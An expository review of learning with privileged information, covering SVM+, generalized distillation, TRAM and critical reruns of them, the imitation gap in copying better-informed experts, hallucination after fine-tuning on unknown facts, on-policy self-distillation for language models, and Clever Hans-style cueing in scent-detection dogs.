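The guarantee for SVM+ is weaker than the one for the all-knowing trainer because the learner still has to find a good correcting function. In standard situations, the learner approaches the best correcting function only at the slow 1/√n rate. Vapnik and Izmailov say the rate can be faster if the trainer chooses the right kind of Z and the right set of correcting functions. They guess that a really intelligent trainer can do this, so the faster rate depends partly on an assumption about the trainer.

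Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, take two conditions for success from Vapnik and Izmailov's work:

1. A rule that sees both X and Z is more accurate than the best rule that sees only X.
2. Knowledge of that rule can be carried over to improve the rule that sees only X.

Researchers can easily check whether Z improves accuracy on a given dataset, but it is much harder to show that the improvement will carry over to a rule that doesn't use Z.

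### A teacher model that sees Z

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* extended this to a teacher that sees Z, and called the method generalized distillation. It has two training stages:

1. Train the teacher to predict yᵢ from zᵢ, then record its probabilities for each training case as a "soft label" sᵢ. Some later versions give the teacher X as well.
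2. Train the student f on xᵢ alone, by minimizing

(1/n) Σ [(1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here ℓ is log loss, and λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher instead of learning from the original labels. The trainer can also soften the teacher's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a "temperature" T. Scores of 4 and 0 for two classes give the first class a probability of 98 per cent at T = 1, but 73 per cent at T = 4. Developers use a similar method on language models, where the teacher is a copy of the model that is given the answer.

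Soft labels should let the student learn from fewer scans when Z helps predict cancer. Suppose 30 per cent of scans with the same pixels come from patients with cancer. Labels of 0 and 1 then have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If Z divides these scans into two equal groups with cancer rates of 10 and 50 per cent, an ideal teacher gives soft labels of 0.1 and 0.5. These also average 0.3, but their variance is only 0.04, so the student can estimate the average equally well from about a fifth as many scans.

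If Z is a biopsy report that settles the answer, the ideal soft labels are 0 and 1 again, so the student gains nothing. Distillation should therefore work best when Z shows how uncertain a case is.

*Unifying distillation* tested the method on four simulated problems, with 50 input features and 200 training cases. The table gives the average accuracy on 10,000 new cases.

| What Z contains | Student without Z | Distilled student | Teacher, which still sees Z |
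| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exact distance from the true boundary | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| The three features that matter | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| A noise-free copy of X | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| Three features that matter, different in each case | 55% | 56% | 96% |

The noise-free copy determines every label, yet it hardly helped the student, and the difference was not statistically significant. The student cannot learn how to deal with the noise from knowing what X would have been without it, because the noise is independent of that value. In the last problem, the student could learn only linear rules, and no linear rule on X fits the labels.

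With probes, distillation can even have exactly zero effect. Suppose the teacher is a probe that sees X and Z, the student is a probe that sees only X, and both finish training on the same cases with log loss, at T = 1 and without regularization. When the teacher finishes, the corrections to its weights cancel out, so Σ(yᵢ − sᵢ)xᵢ = 0. If pᵢ is the student's estimate for case i, it follows that

Σ(sᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

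The soft labels therefore change the student's weights by the same total amount as the original labels would, so the student learns the same rule it would have learned without Z. The simulations avoided this because their teachers saw only Z. In the two that succeeded, Z was also much simpler than X.

Provodin and colleagues calculate that distillation slightly increases the variance of the student's weights in linear regression, but they leave out a small term. With that term included, the same cancellation applies and the weights do not change.

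TRAM, short for "transfer and marginalize", uses a network with two heads, or sets of final layers. Mark Collier and colleagues introduced it in 2022, partly to cope with labels from lazy or malicious annotators. Shared layers turn x into features for both heads, but only one head also receives z. Training that head also trains the shared layers. The other head learns to predict the label from the shared features without changing the shared layers, and users keep only this head and the shared layers. The head with z is intended to account for a careless annotator's mistakes, so that the shared layers can learn mainly how x relates to the label.

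### The critics' reruns

Provodin and colleagues repeated the two successful simulations with more training cases.

| Training cases | Distance as Z: student without Z | Distance as Z: distilled | Relevant features as Z: student without Z | Relevant features as Z: distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
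| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.97 | 0.97 |

They point out that Z gave almost perfect information about each case's distance from the boundary, which a real trainer is unlikely to have. The advantage also disappeared as the number of cases grew.

In another of the original tests, the teacher saw images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels and the student saw them at 7 × 7. Distillation appeared to help with 300 or 500 training images. But training stopped after 50 passes through the data, and the advantage quickly disappeared when Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer. The original comparison also didn't count the 50 passes needed to train the teacher.

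A test on a robot arm had a more basic problem. The original code divided the soft labels themselves by the temperature, so higher temperatures pushed the student's targets towards zero. The student performed best when Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher's output with zeros. The improvement had therefore come from the scaling and not from any information in the teacher's output.

For TRAM, the researchers repeated a simulation in which the labels follow the curve sin(2πx), except that an unreliable annotator gives random labels 30 per cent of the time. Z shows which labels came from that annotator. TRAM needed fewer passes through the data than an ordinary network. But it did just as well when they replaced Z with zeros, so the faster training came from the network's design. With enough training, the ordinary network did as well as TRAM.

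Finally, Provodin and colleagues tested both methods on four real datasets. For online shoppers, Z was whether they clicked on an item or put it in their basket, and Y was whether they bought it. For heart disease, Z was social and demographic data such as age and income. For asteroids and Korean medical records, they set aside some of the ordinary features as Z. The table gives results on held-back data, with the paper's rescaled AUC converted to the usual scale.

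| Dataset | Teacher with Z | Network without Z | Distilled | TRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoppers (AUC) | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Heart disease (AUC) | 0.837 | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| Hazardous asteroids (accuracy) | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Smoking and drinking (accuracy) | 73.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 66.5% |

Every teacher did better with Z, but the distilled students did not reliably improve. Their log loss was slightly lower on three of the four datasets, by less than the variation between runs.

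### What the reruns leave standing

These results are strong evidence against several reported successes, and against the assumption that adding Z to training will usually help. They also show that a convincing experiment needs an ordinary model trained for long enough and a check that replacing Z with a constant removes the benefit.

The results are weaker evidence against the original theory, which predicted that the learner would need fewer labels, not that it would learn a better rule. In the first simulation, 200 labels with Z were about as useful as 2,000 without it. If both learners are approaching the same best possible predictor, the gap between them should close as labels accumulate. *Unifying distillation* had also reported smaller benefits with larger samples.

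The three real datasets whose sizes Provodin and colleagues give had between about 90,000 and 900,000 cases, so labels were plentiful. A trainer is more likely to need help when labels are scarce, as they were for Elliker and colleagues' dogs. Repeating the comparison many times with a few hundred real cases would be more informative. Provodin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out a benefit from Z, but they say nobody has verified that the gains with few labels extend to realistic problems.

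Besides speeding up learning, Z can help a learner remove wrong labels. In the TRAM simulation, the random labels average zero, so the average label at each x is 0.7 sin(2πx). Both networks ended up close to this flattened curve because it is the best prediction of the recorded labels. A learner that sees Z could instead discard the unreliable annotator's labels and learn the true curve from the rest. TRAM kept the bad labels in its training, so its failure to recover the true curve is not evidence against using Z to remove them.

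A trainer can also use Z to label more cases. *Unifying distillation* trained a teacher on 300 labelled images of everyday objects, then had it give soft labels to a full training set of 50,000. The teacher saw clean images and the student saw the same images with added noise. The student improved significantly. Distilling on only the original 300 did not help, so the benefit came from the additional labels. Provodin and colleagues make a similar point about other work with unlabelled data, and do not count it as transfer of knowledge from Z. It is still a practical use of Z for a trainer, with the teacher providing privileged labels and the student learning from them in the ordinary way.

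### How complicated Z can be

Sharoni and Sabato studied a simple method called Privileged ERM (empirical risk minimization), which chooses two rules. One uses X to classify cases, and the other uses Z to select training cases to ignore, perhaps because an unreliable annotator labelled them. The method minimizes the number of training cases that it ignores or misclassifies.

Ignoring a case counts the same as getting it wrong, so this total can't be lower than the number of training mistakes that the best rule on X makes by itself. Z can improve the guarantee only by making the training results a more reliable guide to new cases. But if Z is very detailed, the rule for ignoring cases becomes flexible, and the share of cases it ignores in training may be far from the share it would ignore in general.

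Sharoni and Sabato prove that the standard error bound for Privileged ERM can match or beat the one for ordinary training only if the VC dimension of the rules on Z is at most about 2.25 times that of the rules on X. If X is a 7 × 7 image, linear rules on it have a VC dimension of 50, so the limit for Z is about 112. If Z is a 28 × 28 image, linear rules on it have a VC dimension of 785. Privileged ERM therefore has no guaranteed advantage from the sharper images, although a detailed record is often the most obvious thing for a trainer to share.

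A 2010 theory paper claimed that the VC dimensions of the two sets of rules add up. Sharoni and Sabato disprove this with an example of three training cases. Suppose the available classifiers can make any of these sets of mistakes: none, {1}, {3} or {1, 2}. The rules on Z can ignore none, {2}, {3} or {1, 3}. Each collection has a VC dimension of 1. But by combining one set from each collection, the learner can produce every subset of the three cases. For example, {3} and {2} give {2, 3}, while {1, 2} and {3} give all three. The combined VC dimension is therefore 3 instead of 2, so the learner can fit chance patterns in the data more freely than the earlier analysis allowed.

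Sharoni and Sabato's limit comes from comparing worst-case guarantees for one method, so a detailed Z might still help on a particular problem. As they suggest, it might also reduce computation by identifying outliers. For instance, if Z showed which labels were wrong in a noisy parity problem, the learner could discard those examples and find the secret positions by Gaussian elimination.

### Potential and realized value

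*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, from September 2026, mainly distinguishes the potential of Z, meaning how much better a learner could do if it always had Z, from how much of that advantage remains in a rule that works without Z. The paper does not cite Provodin and colleagues, but this distinction fits their results. On the four real datasets, Z had potential, but neither method kept any of the advantage when Z was unavailable.

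PAC-Bayes theory spreads weight over many rules instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a prior, a set of weights fixed before it sees the data. It then multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−βr) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here r is the rule's training error, and β sets how strongly errors count. Let A be the prior average of e^(−βr) over rules that see only X, and let B be the same average over rules that see X and Z. The paper proves that the bound on the true error is lower with Z exactly when

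ln B − ln A > 0

Suppose two equally weighted rules have training errors of 0.3 and 0.5, and Z would reduce the first error to 0.1. With β = 10, A is 0.028 and B is 0.187, so the difference between their logarithms is 1.89 and Z has potential. The measure also accounts for how hard a good rule is to find, because a single excellent rule among millions of poor ones would raise B very little.

The learner then has to turn each rule that uses Z into one that does not. SVM+ does this by discarding the correcting function, and another method averages the predictions over the likely values of Z. Let D be the resulting increase in average training error. According to the paper, the rules without Z keep an advantage over ordinary training, in the form of a lower error bound, if

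ln B − ln A > βD

In the example, suppose removing Z raises the first rule's error back to 0.3. That rule has 98 per cent of the weight, so D is 0.196 and βD is 1.96. This is more than 1.89, so the condition fails.

The condition can never hold. The paper's first lemma proves that ordinary training already gives the weights with the lowest bound for rules that see only X. Removing Z leaves another set of weights on the same rules, so it cannot produce a lower bound. A stricter test in the paper, meant to prove a difference in true error, fails for the same reason. Z might still reduce the true error, since a bound only limits how large the error can be, but these tests cannot show that it does.

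The experiments test how closely ln B − ln A follows the actual benefit of Z. In one simulation, a model had to estimate two overlapping clusters from only eight points, and Z said which cluster each point came from. As the researchers varied the overlap, the measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the improvement on new data. But under the paper's definitions the measure cannot be positive here, because a point together with its cluster label is never more probable than the point alone. The sign test would therefore have indicated no potential in any setting, although Z helped, and only changes in the measure were informative.

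The other simulation is closer to training a detector. A classifier had to learn a circular boundary from 50 points, with corrupted labels near the boundary. Z was a rough measurement of each point's distance from the boundary, and the classifier used it to give less weight to doubtful labels. As the researchers made Z noisier, the measure and the gain in accuracy both fell towards zero.

In both simulations, the rules with and without Z had the same parameters, so removing Z required no further approximation. Distillation and TRAM failed at that step on the real datasets, so the experiments do not show whether the measure can predict such failures. The theorems also require a loss with an upper limit, which log loss does not have, and the paper warns that A and B may be hard to compute for large models.

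## Copying an expert who knows more

In a demonstration, a trainer who knows Z performs the task for the learner to copy. The learner usually predicts each step from the ones before it, so the trainer's early steps become input for predicting the later ones, whereas a label never becomes part of the learner's input. Those early steps carry some of what the trainer knew.

### Two doors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind a red door or a blue one. An expert who knows where it is opens the correct door and says "it is here". A learner trains on thousands of transcripts that record only which door the expert opened and what the expert said.

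Half of the transcripts begin with the red door, so the best prediction for the first step is 50 per cent for each door. All of them continue with "it is here", so the best prediction for those words is 100 per cent, whichever door came first. If the learner acts on its own predictions, it opens the correct door half the time but outputs "it is here" every time.

The learner did as well in training as any learner can without knowing the prize's location. On the expert's transcripts, its average log loss is 0.69 for the door and zero for the words, and more transcripts would not improve this. The expert's words were true because it chose the door knowing the prize was there. Its choice of the red door therefore proves that the prize is behind it, but the learner picks either door with equal probability, so its choice is no evidence of where the prize is.

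With labels, the learner would have known just as little but would not have been overconfident. Suppose the trainer picks a door at random and labels it 1 if the prize is there and 0 if not. The learner's best estimate is then 0.5 for either door.

### Actions mistaken for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse almost the same game, with a prize in one box and a frog in the other. Their subject is sequence models, which predict each item in a sequence from the earlier items and include today's language models. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. A model that has learned to predict the expert's games will in effect apply Bayes' rule:

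P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 in the fraction are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The calculation is correct if the expert opened the box. If the model chose the box, those probabilities don't apply, but the model still assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

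Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable no longer carries information about its usual causes. The two probabilities then drop out of the formula, and the model is as uncertain as it was before:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

It can still learn from what it finds in the box.

Ignoring this distinction can even lead a model to treat failure as evidence of success. In another of their examples, the best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model tries a machine and wins nothing. The odds that this machine is the best, rather than any particular rival, should fall to a third of what they were. But a model that treats its own choice as the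 expert's also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert picks the best machine six times as often as any other. Overall the odds double, so the model becomes more confident in the machine after it fails to pay.

In one run, such a model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show. When they treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three.

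These models used explicit formulas, so it was easy to remove a factor. A neural network trained on transcripts has no such factor, so it needs different training. In counterfactual teaching, as Ortega and colleagues call it, the learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert reveals what he would have done, the trainer scores the learner's prediction against that, and the game continues from the learner's action. At the two doors, an expert who sees the learner open the wrong one would not say "it is here". After enough games, the learner would say "it is here" only half the time, although it would still open the correct door only half the time.

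Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the live expert. If the learner opens the blue door but the expert in the transcript opened the red one, the transcript does not show what the expert would have said after the learner's choice. Another transcript in which the expert opened the blue door doesn't help either, because in that game the prize was behind it. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem matters little when the observations reveal the hidden variable.

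### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines the imitation gap as the difference between a teacher's policy, or rule for choosing actions, and the policy a student learns by copying the teacher with less information. The student learns the average of the teacher's action probabilities over all the situations it can't tell apart, just as a detector trained with log loss learns the average label. An average label is a useful probability, but an average policy can perform terribly because it chooses at random among actions that suit different situations.

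One example is a game with three or more doors. In the four-door version, the first door has a fixed code and gives 1 point to anyone who enters it. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and the good one changes from game to game. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it. A student that copies the teacher can't tell which is good, so it picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point per game on average. It could earn 1 point every game if it learned the code by trial and error, but it can't learn the code by copying because the teacher never opens the first door.

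In another example, the student starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see one square in each direction. It should pick a direction and keep going. But the teacher can see the goal, and goes left in half the games and right in the other half, so the student learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the ends are 10 squares away, seeing one takes 81 steps on average instead of 9.

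### Asking the expert along the way

An obvious response is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner actually reaches. A common method, DAgger, lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done at each point, adds these answers to the training data and retrains the learner.

Including labels from the student's own attempts can help a great deal. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares training with and without them for a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. With 26,373 labels, all from the teacher's attempts, the robot succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time. With the same number of labels, but some from the student's attempts, it succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time. With 111,555 labels from the teacher's attempts alone, it succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time.

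Much of that benefit probably came from showing the robot situations that a competent teacher never gets into. The expert's answers matter even more when some information is hidden from the learner. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) prove that a learner that trains on its own attempts can match, or nearly match, the expert's average performance over a long task, provided that its observations eventually identify the hidden information and it can recover from early mistakes.

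They tested this on a game with five levers, one of them correct, and noisy feedback after each pull. The learner that trained on its own attempts matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The learner that only copied demonstrations succeeded at some noise levels and failed at others that were only slightly different. When it failed, it picked a lever at random and pulled it for the rest of the game, so after 2,000 pulls it was right in only one game in five. Developers of self-driving cars had seen similar behaviour in systems that kept repeating their last steering or braking action.

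*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that copying a privileged expert could beat reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, in simulated robot control where the hidden state changed without randomness. Plain copying got worse as tasks grew from 50 to 450 steps, while DAgger declined much less. A lack of randomness cannot be enough for copying to work, because the corridor has none once the game begins and the student still wanders. Copying presumably worked for the simulated robots because their observations revealed most of the information they needed.

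Asking the teacher does not close the gap if the student gets only one try at the two doors, because nothing it sees beforehand indicates where the prize is. Asking also fails in the game with the coded door, because the teacher always names the door worth 2 and never tells the student to enter the code. In the corridor, the teacher's answers near the middle still average out to half left and half right.

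Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, get better results by giving the student a record of its earlier attempts. Suppose the goal is behind one of three doors and stays there for several attempts. The student tries door A and fails. The expert then starts afresh and goes straight to the goal, which is behind B in half of such games and behind C in the other half. By learning to predict the expert's choices from its record, the student learns to try B or C next and never return to A. It finds the goal in two attempts on average, compared with three for a student that picks at random every time. Across 11 environments, Poddar and colleagues report about twice the returns of other methods for the same amount of exploration.

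The expert in this method never explores, so the student can learn to search only through actions that an informed expert would take in some version of the task. For example, a doctor who already knows the diagnosis never orders the test that would reveal it, so a student who copies the doctor won't learn to order it. Weihs and colleagues add rewards to handle such cases, so their student copies the teacher where it can reproduce the teacher's choices and relies on reinforcement learning elsewhere.

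### Answers the model does not know

A similar mismatch can arise when developers fine-tune a language model on answers written by people. The writer can look up a fact, but the model has only the question and what it picked up in earlier training. If it never picked up the fact, it may learn to give a confident answer of the right general kind, like the learner at the two doors.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested this conjecture, which was already common. The study had models answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of fine-tuning examples that introduced new facts. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples consistent with their existing knowledge. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

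*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found the same pattern. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format and reached 93 per cent accuracy on questions held back from training. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, this accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, so its errors roughly tripled. In a control run without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

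These results are good evidence that the unknown facts cause the damage, but they only partly fit the conjecture. A model that had merely learned to bluff would still answer correctly when it knew the answer, but this model started to miss questions it had been getting right, which the paper describes as forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a consistent finding that after a model learns new facts, the names in the newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

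The same paper also reviews evidence for the copying explanation. When fine-tuned models are given questions they cannot answer, their responses resemble the ones paired with unknown examples in fine-tuning. Forgetting and copying may both be at work. Forgetting is a reason to protect what the model already knows, and copying is a reason to change the training answers to questions it cannot answer.

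It is also hard to tell which facts a model doesn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) counts a fact as known only if the model recalls it consistently. Calderon and colleagues, whom it cites, used a similar test and found that models' main difficulty is recalling facts, not storing them. Some "unknown" examples may therefore contain facts that the model has stored but rarely retrieves, and training on those could be less harmful. *Stick to What You Know* also lists controlled studies that found the basic effect beyond quiz questions, in longer texts and in individual claims within instruction data.

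If models copy the responses paired with questions they can't answer, a trainer could write "I don't know" as the response to those questions. But the trainer would have to test the model to find out which questions it can't answer, which again means collecting labels on the model's own attempts.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

In 2026 many researchers took up a method that collects such feedback automatically. On-policy self-distillation uses two copies of one language model. The student sees only a problem, and the teacher also sees its solution. By August there were more than two hundred papers on the method, according to Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review that describes the standard version:

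1. The student writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the problem, the solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For an attempt of N tokens, let Tₙ(v) and Sₙ(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at position n. The loss is

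(1/N) Σₙ Σᵥ min( Tₙ(v) ln(Tₙ(v)/Sₙ(v)), 0.05 )

Without the cap of 0.05, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The cap keeps any single token from dominating. If we ignore the cap, each update raises the student's score for a token in proportion to Tₙ(v) − Sₙ(v), or lowers it if the difference is negative. For example, if at some point the student gives "wait" a probability of 20 per cent and the teacher gives it 2 per cent, the student becomes less likely to write "wait" there.

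The method should avoid self-delusion, because the teacher responds to the student's own words, including its mistakes. The imitation gap is unusual here because a mathematical problem determines its answer, so the student could in principle work out everything in the solution. Until it does, though, it has good reason to hesitate and check, unlike a teacher that has seen the answer.

Robert and Qader report that, in the founding paper, Zhao and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 36.7 per cent to a peak of 43.9 per cent on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. By the end of training, accuracy was 41.1 per cent. The student needed one short attempt per problem, while GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning, used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. In one comparison, however, each training step took nearly twice as long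 as a GRPO step. Robert and Qader also warn that AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three percentage points.

### Less hesitation

Robert and Qader review work in which other researchers found that the method could lower performance by up to 17 per cent in models trained to reason at length. This may be because the student copies the confidence of a teacher that was given the answer.

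Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, counted signs of hesitation in the responses of Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer directly. When student and teacher both used the direct mode, the share of responses containing "wait" fell from 31.6 to 18.2 per cent, and the share containing self-corrections such as "actually" fell from 35.7 to 21.0 per cent. When the teacher used the thinking mode instead, these shares rose to 47.0 and 49.9 per cent. So the teacher's usual way of reasoning can outweigh the effect of knowing the solution.

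It is less clear that lost hesitation causes the lost accuracy. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) also found that teachers with extra information gave lower probabilities to words such as "wait", "but" and "check". They did so on both short direct attempts, which led to better students, and long thinking attempts, which led to worse ones. When the researchers relaxed the loss on these words, the students used them about as often as before. The teacher's extra knowledge therefore does suppress hesitation, but this does not by itself explain why some students improve and others get worse.

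### Replacing the solution

If the student improves because the teacher is given the answer, the improvement should shrink when the teacher is given something else instead. Several groups tested this in 2026.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that this was neither a solution nor a hint. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared full solutions with bare answers and with short descriptions of the problem. The table shows each student's average change from the untrained model across the benchmarks, in percentage points. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

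| Study and Qwen3 size | Teacher's mode | Solution to the problem | Final answer only | Solution to another problem | Nothing extra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tian and colleagues, 1.7B | thinking | +8.0 | +6.2 | – | – |
| Tian and colleagues, 8B | thinking | +4.5 | +4.6 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B | thinking | +3.1 | +2.4 | – | +1.8 |
| Li and colleagues, mean of 1.7B, 4B and 8B | thinking | +2.7 | – | – | +1.9 |
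| Ichihara and colleagues, 1.7B | thinking | +3.6 | improved | +4.3 | improved |
| Ichihara and colleagues, 4B | direct | +4.4 | −3.4 | +7.4 | −17.8 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, 8B | direct | +10.7 | – | +21.0 | – |

The students all wrote direct attempts. Tian and colleagues report each benchmark's best score during training, so their figures are probably too high.

When the teacher used the thinking mode, much of the student's gain came without any extra information. The student was apparently learning to reason more like the same model in its thinking mode. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even a teacher given the answer to the wrong problem produced a gain of 1.7 points. Giving the teacher a polished solution produced 1.3 points more than giving it nothing extra, but this difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of information.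 The benefit was clearer in another model, SmolLM3-3B, where giving the teacher a full record of the reasoning added two points halfway through training. By the end, however, all the SmolLM3 students they compared were worse than the model before this training.

In the experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, an unrelated solution worked better than the right one at the larger sizes. The unrelated solution cannot have given the teacher the answer, so it must have changed how the teacher responded. When the examples were physics problems instead of mathematical ones, accuracy fell sharply and many responses became endless repetition.

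When the teacher was given nothing extra, their student's accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a teacher with the same weights, prompt, mode and temperature as the student would give the same probabilities, so the loss would start at zero and training would not change the student. The two copies must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in the wording of their prompts. The drop shows how sensitive the method is to such details, and is poor evidence that a worked solution is necessary.

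The papers also disagree on whether the method works when both copies answer directly. Ichihara and colleagues report gains of 4.4 and 10.7 points from the correct solution, but Li and colleagues found that average accuracy across three sizes fell from 15.8 to 15.2 per cent. Both groups trained on the same collection of problems, but differences in other settings may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that results depended on the model, the length of the attempts and the number of training steps, and they conclude that the method is too sensitive to be a generally reliable way to improve reasoning.

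The solution's content may matter more for weaker students. In Tian and colleagues' study, the full solution beat the bare answer by 1.8 points at the smallest model size but made almost no difference at the larger ones. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, showed the teacher one of the student's own correct attempts instead of the reference solution. With the 8B model, this combined with GRPO scored 65.6 per cent, compared with 64.8 for a teacher with the reference solution and 64.0 for GRPO alone. These differences are small for benchmarks of about 30 problems each. At smaller sizes, the reference solution worked better overall.

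Mathematics may also be a poor test of privileged information, because a good student can often find the answer without it. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained models to plan trips and handle customer requests, using records of a stronger model's actions. They found that extra information can change the teacher's behaviour so much that the student struggles to learn from it. Their main method therefore trains teacher and student together and penalizes the teacher for behaving too differently from the student. It outperformed the usual combination of copying and reinforcement learning, even when the latter had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. This penalty should narrow the imitation gap, because it favours a teacher whose actions the student could plausibly have chosen.

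### Asking for a probability

A trainer can teach a detector to output a probability instead of copying an expert's behaviour, and use Z only to determine the correct label. For example, radiologists who have read the biopsy report can describe a tumour in definite terms, and a network trained to write their descriptions will tend to learn that definite wording. A network trained with log loss on the biopsy results will tend to give a lower probability when the image is ambiguous.

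The same change fixes the false certainty in the two-door example. The learner opens a door and states the probability that the prize is there, and the trainer checks. Complete certainty has zero log loss on the expert's transcripts, but here its log loss is infinite whenever the door is wrong, which is half the time. The learner therefore does best by answering 50 per cent. It still finds the prize only half the time, but people who rely on it can now tell that it is guessing.

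The trainer can collect a language model's own answers, look up which are right, and train a probe or the model itself to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The answers have to be the model's own because nearly all of the expert's are right, so a learner trained on those could get a low loss by always estimating close to 100 per cent. If users prefer words to numbers, a fixed rule can turn a low estimate into "I'm not sure".

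## Ways the trainer's knowledge leaks into training

A trainer who uses Z only to set the labels may still reveal some of it in other ways. The learner responds to anything that correlates with the label, which can include the trainer's posture, how someone prepared the samples or the choice of cases. A detector that relies on such leaks can do very well in training and in ordinary tests, but fail when nobody involved knows the answer.

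### Cues from people who know the answer

Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, the dog trainer Carla Simon recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated him for over a year. Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to small movements by his questioners, such as a tilted head or a raised eyebrow. Hans could answer strangers, but only if he could see the face of someone who knew the answer. Pfungst could not control his own body language well enough to stop the horse from reading it.

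The questioner's face was part of the horse's input X, and it changed with Z. Rewarding Hans for right answers therefore trained him to watch faces, which was presumably much easier than learning to add. This could happen without anyone cheating. A dog handler who knows where the sample is may likewise slow down, shorten the leash or turn towards it. In a real search the handler doesn't know where the target is, so the same movements can only reveal what he suspects.

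*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether a handler's suspicions are enough to produce alerts. Eighteen drug- or explosives-detection teams each completed eight short searches in the rooms of a church, 144 in all. No room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. The researchers falsely told the handlers that in some searches a piece of red paper would mark the location of a scent. They also hid food and toys as decoys. The four conditions were paper alone, a decoy alone, paper at a decoy, and neither.

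*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* reports 225 alerts. The average number of alerts did not differ between conditions, but their locations did. In rooms with paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced the location of alerts more than the decoys did. Searches with no alerts were more common in rooms without paper.

*Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) reports that teams in Lit and colleagues' experiment alerted in 85 per cent of the searches, and that only one team made no alerts. It makes two main criticisms of the experiment. First, an experimenter briefly carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms at the start of each day to make the handlers believe that targets were hidden there, and the bags may have left some odour. Lit and colleagues answered that no dog had alerted near the door where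 the bags had stood, but they ran no searches in rooms that the bags had never entered. Second, they made no videos, so nobody can check how often handlers called an alert that the dog had not given.

The experiment also had no comparison group of handlers who expected no target, because all the handlers had reason to expect one in every room. It is therefore good evidence that a handler's belief affects where a team reports a scent, but weak evidence about how many false alerts such beliefs cause.

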